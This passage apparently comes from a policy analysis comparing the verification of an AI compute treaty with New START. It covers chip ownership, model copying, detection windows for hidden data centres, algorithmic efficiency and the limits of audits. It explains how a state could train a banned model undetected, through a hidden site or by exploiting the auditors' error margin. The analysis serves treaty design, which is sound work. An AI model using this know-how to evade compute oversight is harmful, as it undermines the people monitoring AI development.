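Private companies own most AI chips and often rent them to other companies, whereas governments own their missiles. Under New START, each government was free to publish most data about its own forces. A government that published an AI site list would reveal its companies' business plans. Some legislators may also own shares in those companies or take donations from their executives, and technical advisers may hope to work for the companies later. Conflict-of-interest rules would therefore matter more than they did for missiles.

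Software, unlike a missile, is also easy to copy. Inspectors who watch a crew destroy a missile know it is gone, but if they close the hidden data centre after it has trained a banned model, copies may already be elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept this for powerful models that developers have already released openly. They would limit further training but not try to stop people using these models.

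This makes late detection more harmful. If the United States had discovered extra Russian warheads after a year, it could still have loaded more of its own. The hidden chips could finish a run of 10^24 calculations in about 24 hours, which is how long the host has to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so one such run might not matter. A run of 10^26 would leave about 98 days to find the chips. The monitoring assessment should therefore estimate how quickly the agencies would find a hidden data centre, as well as how likely they are to find it.

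Better algorithms would shorten the time available. A limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2021 as in 2011, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its December 2026 statement on training compute that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. If the number needed halved every year, the hidden chips could do the work of the 98-day run in 49 days after one year and about 24 days after two. Smaller sites would also become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail, because tracking new chips and watching known ones depend less on the size of the site. Legislators would need new assessments far more often than they did for New START, perhaps with every 90-day update of the register.

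The last difference is that satellites show fairly clearly what a missile silo is for but reveal very little about what chips compute. A photograph of a data centre shows a building and its cooling equipment, and a steady demand for 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. Inspectors inside the building would have trouble too, because a chip used to answer customers' questions looks the same as one used to train a banned model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin on-site inspections now, but the work is labour-intensive and inspectors cannot watch continuously.

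Auditors would have to examine the records of what the chips had done. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. An error of that size across the 300,000 declared chips would equal the work of 18,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 calculations in a little over five months. A state could therefore declare every chip it owned, pass every chip count and still train a banned model. Legislators would need the auditors' error estimate as well as the site list.
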